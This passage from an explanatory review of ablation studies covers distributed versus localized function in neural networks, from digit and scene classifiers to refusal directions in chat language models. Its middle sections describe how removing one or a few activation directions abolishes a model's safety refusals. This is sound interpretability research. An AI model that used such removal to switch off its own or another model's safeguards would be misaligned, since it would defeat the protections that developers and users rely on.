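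All of this assumes that the contributions are small compared with the total. Four contributions of 12, −5, 4 and −1 also add up to 10, but removing the first leaves −2 and reverses the output. Bullinaria therefore recommends dividing each contribution by the total and checking that the ratios are well below one. In a network with 30 hidden units (units between the input and the output), many contributions were much larger than the total. With 100 hidden units on the same task, very few exceeded it. To become properly distributed, a network needs tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task strictly requires.

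### Damaging image classifiers

Morcos and colleagues tested how much modern networks depend on individual units, using three networks. The first was a plain network with two hidden layers that reads handwritten digits (the MNIST data set). The second was an 11-layer convolutional network that sorts small photographs into ten classes (CIFAR-10). The third was a 50-layer convolutional network for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection with a thousand classes.

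They zeroed increasing numbers of units in random order and plotted accuracy against the fraction zeroed. This cumulative ablation curve falls faster when the network relies more on the zeroed units. They drew units from every layer of the digit network and from the last three layers of each of the two convolutional networks, and repeated each experiment with ten random orders.

Morcos and colleagues mainly compared networks that had learned a pattern with networks that had memorized their training data. To force memorization, they shuffled some of the training labels, so that a picture of a ship might be labeled "frog". Because nothing in the picture predicts a shuffled label, a network can get it right only by memorizing that particular picture. Memorizing many unrelated labels should use more of a network's capacity than learning one rule that covers many pictures, so a random removal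 should be more likely to hit something a memorizing network needs.

As predicted, accuracy on the training pictures fell faster in networks trained on shuffled labels, although more shuffling did not always mean a faster fall. The researchers found the same result in the digit and CIFAR-10 networks when they added random noise to all the units at once, which disturbs random directions in activation space and not just single units.

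Shuffled labels are artificial, so Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks with the same architecture on the ordinary CIFAR-10 data. The networks differed only in their random starting weights, the order of the training pictures and the learning rate, which sets how much the weights change at each step. The five that generalized best to new pictures withstood ablation better than the five that generalized worst. Across all 200, the networks seemed to fall into separate robust and fragile groups, though robustness also correlated with generalization within groups.

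Another experiment used 192 CIFAR-10 networks trained with 96 combinations of settings. The area under the ablation curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new pictures. (A rank correlation of 1 means that two measures put everything in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated.) One could therefore identify good settings fairly reliably by measuring how well the networks withstand ablation, without any test pictures.

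These correlations don't show that relying on fewer units makes a network generalize badly, since another factor, such as the learning rate, could affect both. But they are evidence against the idea that good performance usually comes from a few indispensable units, because the best networks in these experiments depended least on single units.

### Dropout and batch normalization

Dropout, a common training method, might be expected to spread functions across the network, because it switches off a random fraction of the units at every training step and the network has to learn to work without them. Morcos and colleagues trained digit networks with dropout fractions of 10, 20 and 30 percent. Removing units up to the fraction used in training did almost no harm, even in networks that had memorized shuffled labels. Beyond that fraction, the memorizing networks got worse much faster than the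 others.

Their explanation is that dropout leads a network to store just enough copies of each memorized fact for one to survive, and does not encourage more. A network can therefore tolerate damage because it holds duplicates of a function, even if it does not spread that function across many units that each do a small part of it.

Batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activations during training to keep a standard average and spread, had a clearer effect. Convolutional networks trained with it on CIFAR-10 were consistently more robust to ablation than networks trained without it. Their units also had lower class selectivity but higher mutual information with the classes. Mutual information measures how much a unit's activation reveals about a picture's class, and unlike the selectivity index, it captures small amounts of information about many classes. So batch normalization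 seems to produce units that each help with several classes, which is close to distributed storage.

### Selective units that hardly matter

Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time and found that the more class-selective units were not generally more important. If the networks relied on these units to recognize their classes, removing them should have done more harm than removing others. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and harm was 0.095, close to zero, and many highly selective units had little effect when removed. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, meaning that removing more selective feature maps tended to do less harm. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers. In later layers, where selectivity is generally higher, selectivity and harm were unrelated. In the ImageNet network, too, removing selective feature maps did no more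 harm than removing unselective ones.

Morcos and colleagues suggest that selective units may even be bad for a network, and that studying a network through the images that most activate its units may be misleading. They are more cautious about localization, allowing that some directions may well matter much more than others and that there may be ways to predict which, though selectivity isn't a good one. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, name a better predictor, the summed absolute size of a feature map's weights. They also mention a reply in which measuring accuracy class by class revealed some selective units that were critical for a single class.

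### Opposite deficits without separate modules

If functions are stored across the whole network, sharp deficits also need explaining. The hardest to explain are double dissociations, in which one patient can do task A but not task B and another can do B but not A. Neuropsychologists have traditionally concluded from these cases that the two tasks depend on separate modules. In the LSTM, removing unit 776 impairs performance on plural subjects but not singular ones, and removing unit 988 does the reverse.

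Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, asked whether a single network with no modules could produce a double dissociation. They trained a network with 16 hidden units to copy eight binary digits, except that it had to flip the last three if the first four were all ones or all zeros. Of the 256 possible inputs, 224 followed the copying rule and 32 were exceptions. They then damaged the network in various ways.

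| Damage | Errors on rule inputs | Errors on exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling all the weights | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| Removing one hidden unit | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| Removing a different hidden unit | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Removing one connection | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| Removing a different connection | 41.5% | 0.0% |

The two connections give a textbook double dissociation. Bullinaria and Chater think it would be a mistake to conclude from those results alone that the network had one part for the rule and another for the exception, because the crucial units and connections did not perform any identifiable function by themselves. The network had only about twice as many hidden units as it needed, so a few of them had a large influence on the output.

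If that explanation is right, larger networks should not show both opposite deficits. Bullinaria recounts that he and Chater published this finding in 1995. With more hidden units, damage still made the network lose the exceptions first, but it no longer destroyed the rule while sparing the exceptions.

That remaining deficit is also selective, but it isn't tied to any particular part of the network. During training, inputs that follow a common rule all push the weights in the same direction, so the network learns them faster and their totals end up further from the threshold than those of exceptions. In the arithmetic above, removing 30 percent of the contributions lowers a total of 10 to 7, which still gives the right answer, and a total of 3 to 2.1, which gives an error. The network keeps the first behavior and loses the second, whichever 30 of the 100 units are removed. In the table,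 rescaling every weight eliminated nearly all the exceptions and left the rule intact, although it targeted no specific part of the network.

Bullinaria later produced opposite deficits in a well-distributed network by training it on the exceptions about 30 times as often as on the regular items. Light damage then mostly affected the regular items, and heavy damage mostly affected the exceptions. But this required a careful balance between how regular the items were and how often they appeared in training.

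Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, damaged a network that read 40 written words by first working out their meanings and then producing their sounds. A group of "clean-up" units helped the network settle on the exact meaning. Removing connections from the letters to the first hidden layer mainly disrupted abstract words, and removing connections to the clean-up units mainly disrupted concrete ones. Both patterns occur in brain-damaged patients. One patient could read 67 percent of concrete words but only 13 percent of abstract ones, while another could read 36 percent of concrete words and 55 percent of abstract ones.

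No part of this network was dedicated to concrete words. In the model, concrete words have many features of meaning and abstract words have few. Bullinaria explains that both kinds of word used both routes, but concrete words, with their richer meanings, relied more on the clean-up units and abstract words more on the direct connections. Bullinaria sees no real conflict with the 1995 result and thinks the disagreement is over whether to call the two damaged places modules. In Bechtel and Richardson's terms, the network looks like complex localization, because the clean-up units have a function, but one that would be hard to guess from the category of words that suffered.

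Plaut also warns against reading too much into single cases, because lesions of equal size can have quite different effects. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* makes a similar point with another single-mechanism network, in which apparent double dissociations were the tails of a bell curve of lesion effects. If a researcher damages a network in a thousand random ways and reports only the two most lopsided outcomes, those outcomes may look like evidence of two modules.

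### How well the exceptions fit

Supporters of distributed storage can attribute a sharp loss of function after an ablation to memorization, to a network too small for its task, or to a rare exception. Memorization doesn't explain the best-known cases well. Arditi and colleagues tested the refusal direction on instructions they had not used to find it, and Lakretz and colleagues tested the number units on sentences they had constructed themselves. In both cases, the ablation disrupted a general behavior.

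The fragility of some behaviors doesn't explain the number units either. If the behavior were simply fragile, removing any single unit should disrupt it, but removing almost any other unit left performance on the difficult sentences largely intact. The number units also aren't just chance extremes in how much individual units matter. Follow-up work found similar units in network after network, and their function could be identified from their gates, whereas the crucial units in Bullinaria and Chater's networks had no such function.

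Network size is harder to rule out. The relevant measure is how many more units a network has than its task requires. An LSTM with 1,300 units is much larger than one with 16, but predicting English text may well use all its capacity. The number units could then result from a lack of spare capacity. But if a network needs tens or hundreds of times the minimum number of units before its functions spread out, many networks in practical use may fall short, and sharp deficits would be less exceptional than the view implies.

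### What random damage can miss

Tolerance of random damage is weaker evidence for distributed storage than it seems, because accuracy can also decline gradually in a completely localized network. For example, in a network with 1,000 units and 1,000 classes, each unit could be solely responsible for one class. Removing 100 units at random would then eliminate 100 classes and lower accuracy from 100 to 90 percent, and removing 200 would lower it to 80 percent. The evidence from the rats has the same problem, since their maze habit may have been many local associations.

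A network that loses a smaller share of its accuracy than of its units is harder to explain this way, and the digit networks trained with dropout fit that description. But the memorizing networks did too, as long as the fraction of units removed stayed within the dropout fraction used in training. Morcos and colleagues attribute this robustness to spare copies.

Random removal is also a poor way to find a part that matters. If someone zeroes 130 of the LSTM's 1,300 units at random, there is a one in ten chance that unit 776 is among them. Most trials leave it intact, so the average over many trials mainly reflects the effect of removing other units.

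Averaging over classes similarly hides specific losses. A network that completely forgets one class loses up to ten percentage points of accuracy if there are ten equally common classes, but only up to a tenth of a point if there are a thousand. Morcos and colleagues also scored the ImageNet network by whether the right label was among its five best guesses, so removing a unit could move the right label from first place to fourth without changing that score. The evidence for a weak link between selectivity and overall performance is therefore most convincing for the two smaller data sets.

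The paper's title refers to single directions, but its ablations removed only units. The noise experiment disturbed other directions, but only random ones, which barely overlap with any particular direction. A network could therefore pass both tests and still have a direction, like the refusal direction, whose removal would abolish a behavior.

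## The case that a few directions control widespread machinery

A behavior can depend on one direction even if most of the work behind it happens elsewhere. For example, the wire between a thermostat and a boiler carries only an on/off signal. Cutting the wire stops the heating and sending current through it starts the heating, but other parts measure the temperature and produce the heat. On the third reading of sharp deficits, the refusal direction is a similar control point, a low-dimensional signal that determines whether the model refuses, while many other parts detect when to refuse and produce the refusal.

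To refuse a request, a chat model has to detect a reason for refusal, select refusal over compliance, and compose a suitable reply. If the refusal direction controls only the selection, a model without it should still be able to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Requests that call for refusal for different reasons should also produce the same signal along this direction, and the wording of the refusal should depend on something other than this direction.

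### Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

Chat models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so ordinary examples can't show whether a direction represents harmfulness or refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) therefore studied harmful requests that the models answered and harmless ones that they refused, such as "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?" They used three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

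A chat model receives each request inside a template, which adds a few fixed tokens between the request and the reply. Zhao and colleagues recorded the residual stream at the last token of the request and at the last token of the template, both of which can attend to the whole request. At each token, they averaged the activations over harmful requests the model refused and, separately, over harmless requests it answered. They then used cosine similarity to measure which average the exceptions resembled more, the exceptions being harmful requests the model answered and harmless ones it refused. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

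At the last token of the request, the exceptions mostly grouped by harmfulness, so harmless requests grouped with other harmless requests even when the model refused them. At the last token of the template, the exceptions grouped by whether the model refused. The models thus seem to represent harmfulness first and determine the response a few tokens later, so they can respond wrongly even after correctly representing whether a request is harmful.

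Subtracting one average from the other gives a harmfulness direction at the first token and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, their cosine similarity was only about 0.1. Adding either direction to harmless requests could make the models refuse. At the best layer in Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals 94 percent of the time and the refusal direction 100 percent, but the harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

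To separate the effects of the two directions, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question asking whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise, so the correct answer to a harmful request sounded like compliance, the reverse of the usual pattern. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed Qwen2's answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". On harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

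The test shows that the harmfulness direction does more than push the model towards refusing, because that push alone would have made "No" more likely. The test doesn't show that the refusal direction carries no information about harm. If that direction raised both the model's estimate of harm and its tendency to say "No", the two effects could cancel out and leave the answer unchanged.

A later attempt to repeat the test partly succeeded. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, reports that adding a harmfulness direction flipped 33 percent of the answers of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, it flipped 23 percent in the initial version of the test but none in a stricter version that used a random direction as a control. Zhao and colleagues describe their own result as an existence proof.

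They also computed separate harmfulness and refusal directions for categories of risk such as physical harm and illegal activity. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with those for the other categories, while the average for the refusal direction was 0.89. One would expect this pattern if several partly different detectors fed a common signal.

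### Judgment without refusal

The most direct way to test the thermostat picture is to remove the refusal direction and see whether the model can still judge right and wrong. When Reblitz-Richardson did this in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3, the refusal rate fell from 25 percent to zero, while accuracy on moral judgments fell only from 75 to 73 percent. In Llama 3.1, removing the refusal direction lowered accuracy on moral judgments from 75 to 60 percent, while removing random directions left it at about 75 percent. Refusal is apparently separable from moral judgment in OLMo-3 but entangled with it in Llama 3.1.

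A second experiment suggests why. Reblitz-Richardson took matched pairs of requests that call for opposite moral judgments and swapped the parts of their activations that lay in a subspace separating moral from neutral text. If refusal depends on the same broad moral information as judgment, the swap should shift the refusal and judgment signals by similar amounts.

In OLMo-3, swapping 16 dimensions reproduced 66 percent of the full swap's effect on the judgment signal but only 24 percent of its effect on the refusal signal. Widening the subspace from 3 dimensions to 16 made no difference to refusal, and swapping a single harmfulness direction had about the same effect. In Llama 3.1, a similar swap reproduced 79 percent of the effect on judgment and 85 percent of the effect on refusal. Refusal seems to depend on a narrow signal about harm in OLMo-3, and on much of what the model uses for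 moral judgment in Llama. The OLMo-3 figures come from only 42 pairs, and the confidence interval for a closely related difference includes zero, so the contrast is only suggestive.

OLMo-3's developers also released versions of the model from before its chat training. The main moral directions had already formed in these versions, with a cosine of about 0.76 to the final ones. The refusal direction's cosine was only 0.155, about twice what chance would produce. In this model, chat training added most of the refusal signal to machinery that already existed. The base models that Arditi and colleagues examined already distinguished harmful requests along the chat models' refusal direction, so models may differ in how much of the signal chat training adds.

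### Eleven kinds of refusal

Harm is only one reason to decline a request. Joad and colleagues assembled 11 sets of prompts from four public data sets. Six sets concern safety or policy, including hate speech, crime and unqualified professional advice. Two contain requests for things the model can't do, such as those that treat it as a person with a body. Two contain requests that are incomplete or have no definite answer, and the last concerns over-refusal, the refusal of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

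For each set, Joad and colleagues computed a refusal direction from averaged activations, as Arditi and colleagues had done. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6. The highest was 0.92, between crime and hate speech, and the lowest was −0.06, between incomplete requests and over-refusal. The directions fell into two groups, one for safety and policy and one for requests that are impossible or unclear. Sampling noise can't explain the differences, because estimates of the same direction from different prompts had average cosines of at least 0.95.

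A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, so these directions are clearly different. But they also have a lot in common, since two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions have a cosine close to zero.

Adding any of the 11 directions at full strength made Gemma refuse at least 92 percent of harmful prompts and 93 percent of harmless ones. This alone proves little, because a model that refuses nearly everything looks the same whichever direction caused it. The results at lower strengths are more informative. Six directions, three from each group, each had a tested strength at which Gemma refused 65 to 71 percent of harmless prompts. At those strengths it refused 95 to 100 percent of harmful prompts, although the safety directions needed only half the strength of the others. Each direction thus gave about the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing, which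 Joad and colleagues compare to a single control knob. However, refusals of harmful prompts were so close to the maximum that the directions had little room to differ. The direction for incomplete requests was also much weaker in the other two models, and in one of them it had almost no net effect.

The directions differed more in how they made the model refuse. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, Gemma normally objects that stealing is wrong. With the direction for incomplete requests added, it replied that it didn't understand the question. With the direction for requests that treat it as a person, it explained that it was an AI and couldn't act in the physical world. Across 25 harmful prompts, adding this last direction made Gemma cite its own limitations every time. In the Llama model, the wording matched the direction less closely. Adding the same direction most often produced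 an ordinary safety refusal, in 48 percent of cases.

### What survives when the safety direction is gone

Removing a safety direction suppresses safety refusals but leaves many refusals of other kinds. In Gemma, 34 to 45 percent of refusals remained for the four sets of impossible or unclear requests. The figures for the other two models ranged from 11 to 49 percent, but Joad and colleagues selected the test prompts based on Gemma's behavior, so only Gemma's figures measure a change from the model's own behavior before the removal.

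These refusals fell by more than half even though they had nothing to do with safety. A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that every refusal involves a common component c, that safety refusals also involve p, and that refusals of unclear requests also involve q. Let c, p and q have length one and lie at right angles to one another. The two kinds of refusal then have the activations c + p and c + q, and the cosine between them is

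(c + p)·(c + q) / (√2 × √2) = 1/2

which is in the typical range. If c determines whether the model refuses, while p and q affect the wording, adding either vector will cause refusals that differ in style. Removing the direction of c + p from a safety refusal leaves nothing. Removing it from the other kind leaves

(c + q) − ½(c + p) = ½c − ½p + q

which still contains half of the common component. Whether the model then refuses depends on how strong the signal was to begin with, so some refusals should survive and others should not.

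One result fits this picture badly. Removing any one of the 11 directions from Gemma left at least 85 percent of its refusals in place, even though adding any of them could cause refusal. The safety direction in the earlier test was evidently a better estimate of what the refusals have in common. A direction estimated from a more varied selection of prompts also suppressed refusals of many kinds. Apparently, adding any vector with enough of the common component can cause refusal, but removing a vector suppresses refusals only if it closely matches that component.

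Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for the common component. For each kind of refusal, they ranked the SAE features by how much more often they were active on refused prompts than on answered ones. Adding the average direction of the top ten features raised refusal and over-refusal together, as before, while random features had a much weaker and less regular effect. For each kind of refusal, a vector rebuilt from the top features had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.97 with the corresponding refusal direction.

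Many of the features recur across the 11 kinds. In one layer of Gemma, any two lists of the top thousand features, out of 16,384, had at least 767 in common. The paper reports that about 890 features were common to all 11 lists, which can't be right, because that number can't exceed the smallest overlap between any two lists. The overlap may also look larger than it is because nearly all the lists used the same harmless prompts for comparison. The evidence that a shared core exists is therefore stronger than the evidence for its size.

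Features outside the core respond to narrower things, such as requests to predict exact future events or to transcribe audio. Even the shared features don't have fixed meanings. When a language model labeled them from the prompts that activated them most, it linked one feature to missing attachments in the combined data and to malware in the prompts about crime.

### Cones of refusal directions

All the directions so far came from averaging activations over prompts. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead used numerical optimization to search activation space for directions with the right effects. They used criteria much like those of Arditi and colleagues, but also required that adding more of the direction make refusal steadily more likely.

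They then looked for entire regions in which every direction has these properties. Take N vectors of length one, b₁ to b_N, all at right angles to one another. The region consists of every sum

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. With two vectors, this is the quarter of a plane that lies between them, and with more it is a cone. The condition on λ excludes sums that subtract one vector from another, since the effects might then cancel. Wollschläger and colleagues tested 256 directions from each cone and found working cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, though this happened more slowly in larger models.

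Refusal therefore has no unique direction, but may still depend on a single quantity. Suppose a model refuses whenever the sum of two units exceeds 4. A harmful request sets both units to 3, and a harmless one sets both to 0.

| Request | Intervention | Activations | Sum | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | none | (3, 3) | 6 | yes |
| Harmful | remove first unit | (0, 3) | 3 | no |
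| Harmful | remove second unit | (3, 0) | 3 | no |
| Harmless | none | (0, 0) | 0 | no |
| Harmless | add 5 to first unit | (5, 0) | 5 | yes |
| Harmless | add 5 to second unit | (0, 5) | 5 | yes |

Both units pass the tests for a refusal direction, and so does every direction in the two-dimensional cone between them, even though the decision depends only on the sum. This explanation also predicts weaker effects near the edges of larger cones, because an edge direction there captures less of the sum. The cosine between an edge and the central axis of an N-dimensional cone is 1/√N, which is 0.71 in two dimensions and 0.45 in five. Wollschläger and colleagues did find that the edge directions tended to fail first.

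### Why directions at right angles can still interact

If several refusal directions worked through separate mechanisms, removing one should not affect the others. Right angles between the directions guarantee this only at the layer where one is subtracted. The next layer computes a nonlinear function of the whole vector, so its output along one direction may depend on its input along another.

Suppose an activation has a component of 4 along one direction, v, and 2 along another, r, and the next layer adds half of the v component to r. The r component then rises to 4. If a researcher removes v first, the next layer has nothing to add, so the r component stays at 2. Removing v doesn't change r directly, because the two directions are at right angles, but it halves the r component one layer later.

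Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of interaction in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They found a refusal direction at right angles to the one obtained by averaging. Removing either direction while the model processed 128 harmful requests weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Let x be the activation vector at some layer in an ordinary run, and let x₋μ be the vector at the same layer when the researcher removes direction μ there and at every earlier layer. Two directions λ and μ are representationally independent if, at every layer considered,

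cos(x, λ) = cos(x₋μ, λ) and cos(x, μ) = cos(x₋λ, μ)

Under this condition, removing either direction doesn't change how strongly the activations point along the other. Because the condition covers every layer, it also detects indirect effects like the one in the example.

When Wollschläger and colleagues added this condition to their search, they found several directions that hardly affected one another and still influenced refusal more than random directions did. Each new direction tended to have less influence than the last. In Gemma, each additional direction removed reduced refusal further, but by a smaller amount. Removing four or more together reduced refusal more than removing the averaged direction alone. Removing several averaged directions taken from different layers reduced refusal no more than removing one, presumably because they were all versions of the same signal.

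Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. Their evidence shows that the signals are not just copies or consequences of one another, but the signals could still contribute to a single decision. Independent inputs to one decision can have effects that add up, as in the example of the sum, where neither unit influences the other. If a request sets both units to 5, removing one leaves a sum of 5 and the model still refuses, while removing both stops the refusal. The search also optimized all the directions for the same target responses, which the researchers acknowledge may have made fully distinct mechanisms harder to find.

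### Many parts write the signal

A control signal can be low-dimensional even if a large part of the network produces it. Reblitz-Richardson measured how much each attention head in OLMo-3 contributes specifically to the refusal signal. The top head accounted for 11.7 percent of the total and the top ten for 45 percent, and it took 67 heads to reach 80 percent. Layers of neurons also contributed a substantial share of the signal.

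The attention heads involved in refusal seem to have different functions. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) uses pairs of prompts that differ in one word to distinguish heads that attend to harmful content in a request from heads that write refusal signals while the model generates its reply. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) tests whether later heads depend on earlier ones, using both harmful requests and topics that Chinese models censor. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, one head in a middle layer attends to the sensitive words, while later heads attend mostly to formatting and strengthen a signal that favors refusal. Disabling the earlier head weakened the contributions of five of the six later heads tested. The same kind of test found this effect in three of five heads in Phi-4-mini and two of three in a small Gemma model.

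The earlier head doesn't control refusal, although it looks like a trigger. In Phi-4-mini, disabling the corresponding head left 32 of 33 refusals intact, as judged by human raters. Intervening on groups of five or seven heads in one layer left 30. Only interventions across layers made a large difference, and one on ten heads left 8. Many heads write the refusal signal, but it occupies only a few dimensions, so refusal looks distributed when researchers disable heads and localized when they remove directions.

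### One variable or one part of the function

A defender of localization can accept all of this and reply that a single variable still determines whether the model refuses, however many parts of the network compute it and act on it, and that researchers can say where it lies in activation space. A supporter of distributed storage will answer that locating this variable doesn't explain how the model recognizes a harmful request or writes an appropriate refusal, which are the difficult parts.

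The original refusal experiment can't settle whether the direction carries the whole function or controls machinery spread through the network, since both views predict that removing the direction stops refusal and adding it causes refusal. It is more useful to examine what remains after the removal. If the direction carried the whole function, removing it should also remove the ability to recognize harm, but in OLMo-3 moral judgment survived almost intact. That favors the holist view, though Llama 3.1 did lose its moral judgment, so generalizing is risky. Experiments by Zhao and colleagues also support the holist view, since they show that a model can represent a request as harmless and still refuse it.

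The claim that exactly one variable controls refusal also looks too strong. Some refusals persist without the safety direction, and removing several independent directions has a larger effect than removing one. All these directions could still contribute to a single quantity in later layers. Showing this would require finding a direction in those layers whose removal stops every kind of refusal while leaving the earlier signals in place.

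Many kinds of refusal give almost the same trade-off under steering, and refusal directions are more alike than the harmfulness directions behind them. The control-point view explains both results by placing a narrow stage between recognition and response, provided that the control signal can have a few dimensions instead of one. The holist view, that refusal is spread evenly over the network, gives no reason to expect such a stage.

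Part of the disagreement is about what counts as refusal. A few directions come close to controlling whether a model declines or answers. But if refusal means declining the requests a model ought to decline, and doing so sensibly, those directions control only one step of it.

The sharp deficits in grammatical number come from losing stored information rather than a control signal. Removing unit 776 from the LSTM studied by Lakretz and colleagues destroys the network's only reliable record of a distant plural subject. By contrast, removing the refusal direction from OLMo-3 leaves the information about right and wrong in place but stops it from affecting the reply.

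## Class-selective units: loss on one class or on the whole task

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions about class-selective units in image classifiers, in large part because they counted errors differently. Morcos and colleagues counted errors over the whole task. They found that removing class-selective units did no more harm than removing others, and suggested that studying such units might be misleading. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, also counted errors class by class, and found that removing a single unit could lower a network's accuracy on one class by 50 points.

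### Counting losses class by class

Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They then disabled one unit at a time, tested the network on 200 new photographs of each kind of scene, and recorded how much accuracy fell overall and on each class.

One unit in the last convolutional layer responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Every class has the same number of test photographs, so the overall loss is the average of the 365 class losses. The loss on youth hostels therefore adds only

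23 / 365 ≈ 0.06 points

to the overall loss.

The bed unit is not unusual. For more than half the units in its layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on some class by more than 10 points, but no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point. The 50-point drop came from removing a unit that responds to waterfalls. Without it, the network did worst on waterfalls and also did poorly on fountains and hot springs.

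Zhou and colleagues also found that removing more selective units did less harm overall, much as Morcos and colleagues had reported, but more harm to whichever class was most affected. Both results come from the same ablations of the same network, so they can't reflect two different ways of storing classes.

### Could the largest loss be noise?

The largest of 365 losses may look impressive even if none of them is real. Suppose that removing a unit has no systematic effect on any class but tips some borderline photographs, turning 5 percent of the answers from right to wrong and another 5 percent from wrong to right. With 200 photographs per class, the measured loss on each class then has a standard deviation of

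√((0.05 + 0.05) / 200) ≈ 0.022

or 2.2 points. The largest of 365 such random losses is typically about three standard deviations, or 7 points. A unit that mattered to no class in particular could therefore seem to cost some class 7 points, which is uncomfortably close to the 10-point mark that more than half the units passed.

Chance probably doesn't explain the losses from removing the bed and waterfall units, even though Zhou and colleagues picked them as examples from a layer of 256 units. That layer has about 93,000 unit-class pairs, and the largest of that many random losses would be about 4.4 standard deviations, or 10 points. For chance alone to produce a loss of 23 points, removing one unit would have to change whether the network's answer was right on more than half of all photographs.

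As a control, Zhou and colleagues applied a random rotation to a layer's activation space, set one of the rotated coordinates to zero, and again looked for the class with the largest loss. This is directional ablation along a random direction. The largest class losses were smaller for random directions than for units, in both AlexNet and a newer network, ResNet18. Both measurements used the same photographs and the same search for the worst class, so the search alone can't explain the difference. Random directions are often a poor control because they remove so little, but this comparison is fair on average. A rotation leaves the total squared length of the activations unchanged, so a full set of random directions removes as much in total as the full set of units.

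A unit's selectivity for each class helps predict which class its removal will hurt most. If the largest losses were noise, they would fall on arbitrary classes and could not be predicted this way. Zhou and colleagues fitted a predictor on three networks, using only selectivity, and tested it on two others. It was right 38 percent of the time, compared with 0.3 percent for picking one of the 365 classes at random. The predictor was still wrong for most units, so the class that excites a unit most is only a rough guide to the class its removal hurts most.

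### From one unit to twenty

Removing one unit rarely leaves a network unable to recognize a class. To see how many it takes, Zhou and colleagues chose a class and repeatedly removed whichever unit lowered its accuracy the most. On average, removing five units this way lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random units made almost no difference, so the damage depends on which units are removed. Zhou and colleagues apparently chose the units and measured the damage on the same photographs, which would exaggerate the losses somewhat, and the comparison with random units doesn't correct for this.

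*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) avoided this problem by ranking the units on training photographs and measuring the damage on new ones. The network was VGG-16, a deeper convolutional network that sorts photographs into the same 365 scenes and has 512 units in its last convolutional layer. The score for a single scene measures how well the network tells it from the others. Photographs of that scene and of other scenes count equally, so guessing scores 50 percent.

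| Units left in the last convolutional layer | Ski resort against the rest | All 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not reported |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The two-way score understates the damage. If the network hardly ever mistakes another scene for a ski resort, a score of 81.4 percent means it recognizes about 63 percent of ski resorts. Under the same assumption, it recognizes about 28 percent without the top four units and about 7 percent without the top twenty.

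Results were similar for the other scenes. Removing the 20 most important units for a scene left an average score of 53.0 percent, close to guessing, while keeping only those 20 lowered the score by an average of 3.6 points. A network that called every image a ski resort would score 50 percent, so the 20 units kept for ski resorts must still distinguish them from other scenes.

Scenes share many of these units. The 365 lists of 20 units have 7,300 entries, and the layer has 512 units, so a unit appears on about 14 lists on average. The four most important units for ski resorts detect snow, mountains, houses and trees, which many other scenes contain. Bau and colleagues found that units important to many scenes tend to match nameable things like these more closely than units important to one scene or none.

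Overall accuracy also reflects this sharing. It fell by 0.7 points, which adds up to about 256 points over the 365 scene classes. Ski resorts account for about 56 of those points, so the other classes together lost about 200, or roughly half a point each on average. In Bechtel and Richardson's terms, this is complex localization with shared steps. The network needs a small set of units to recognize ski resorts, but it has no unit dedicated to them.

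### Later tests in other networks

Studies of other networks have also found large losses confined to a few classes. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) studied a version of AlexNet trained to tell images apart without class labels. They identified units that responded mainly to faces, bodies, scenes or written words, then removed each group and tested the network on the thousand classes of ImageNet.

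Removing the face units reduced accuracy most on several dog breeds and on objects that often appear with people, such as seat belts. Accuracy on the ten most affected classes fell by an average of 53.2 points, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's top five. Removing the scene units instead raised accuracy on the same classes by 2.4 points. The researchers picked the ten classes using one set of photographs and measured the losses on another, and removing random groups of units of the same size produced no comparable pattern. However, the selective groups were large. In one layer, the four kinds of selective unit made up over a third of all units, so the result is better evidence for specialized populations than for indispensable single units.

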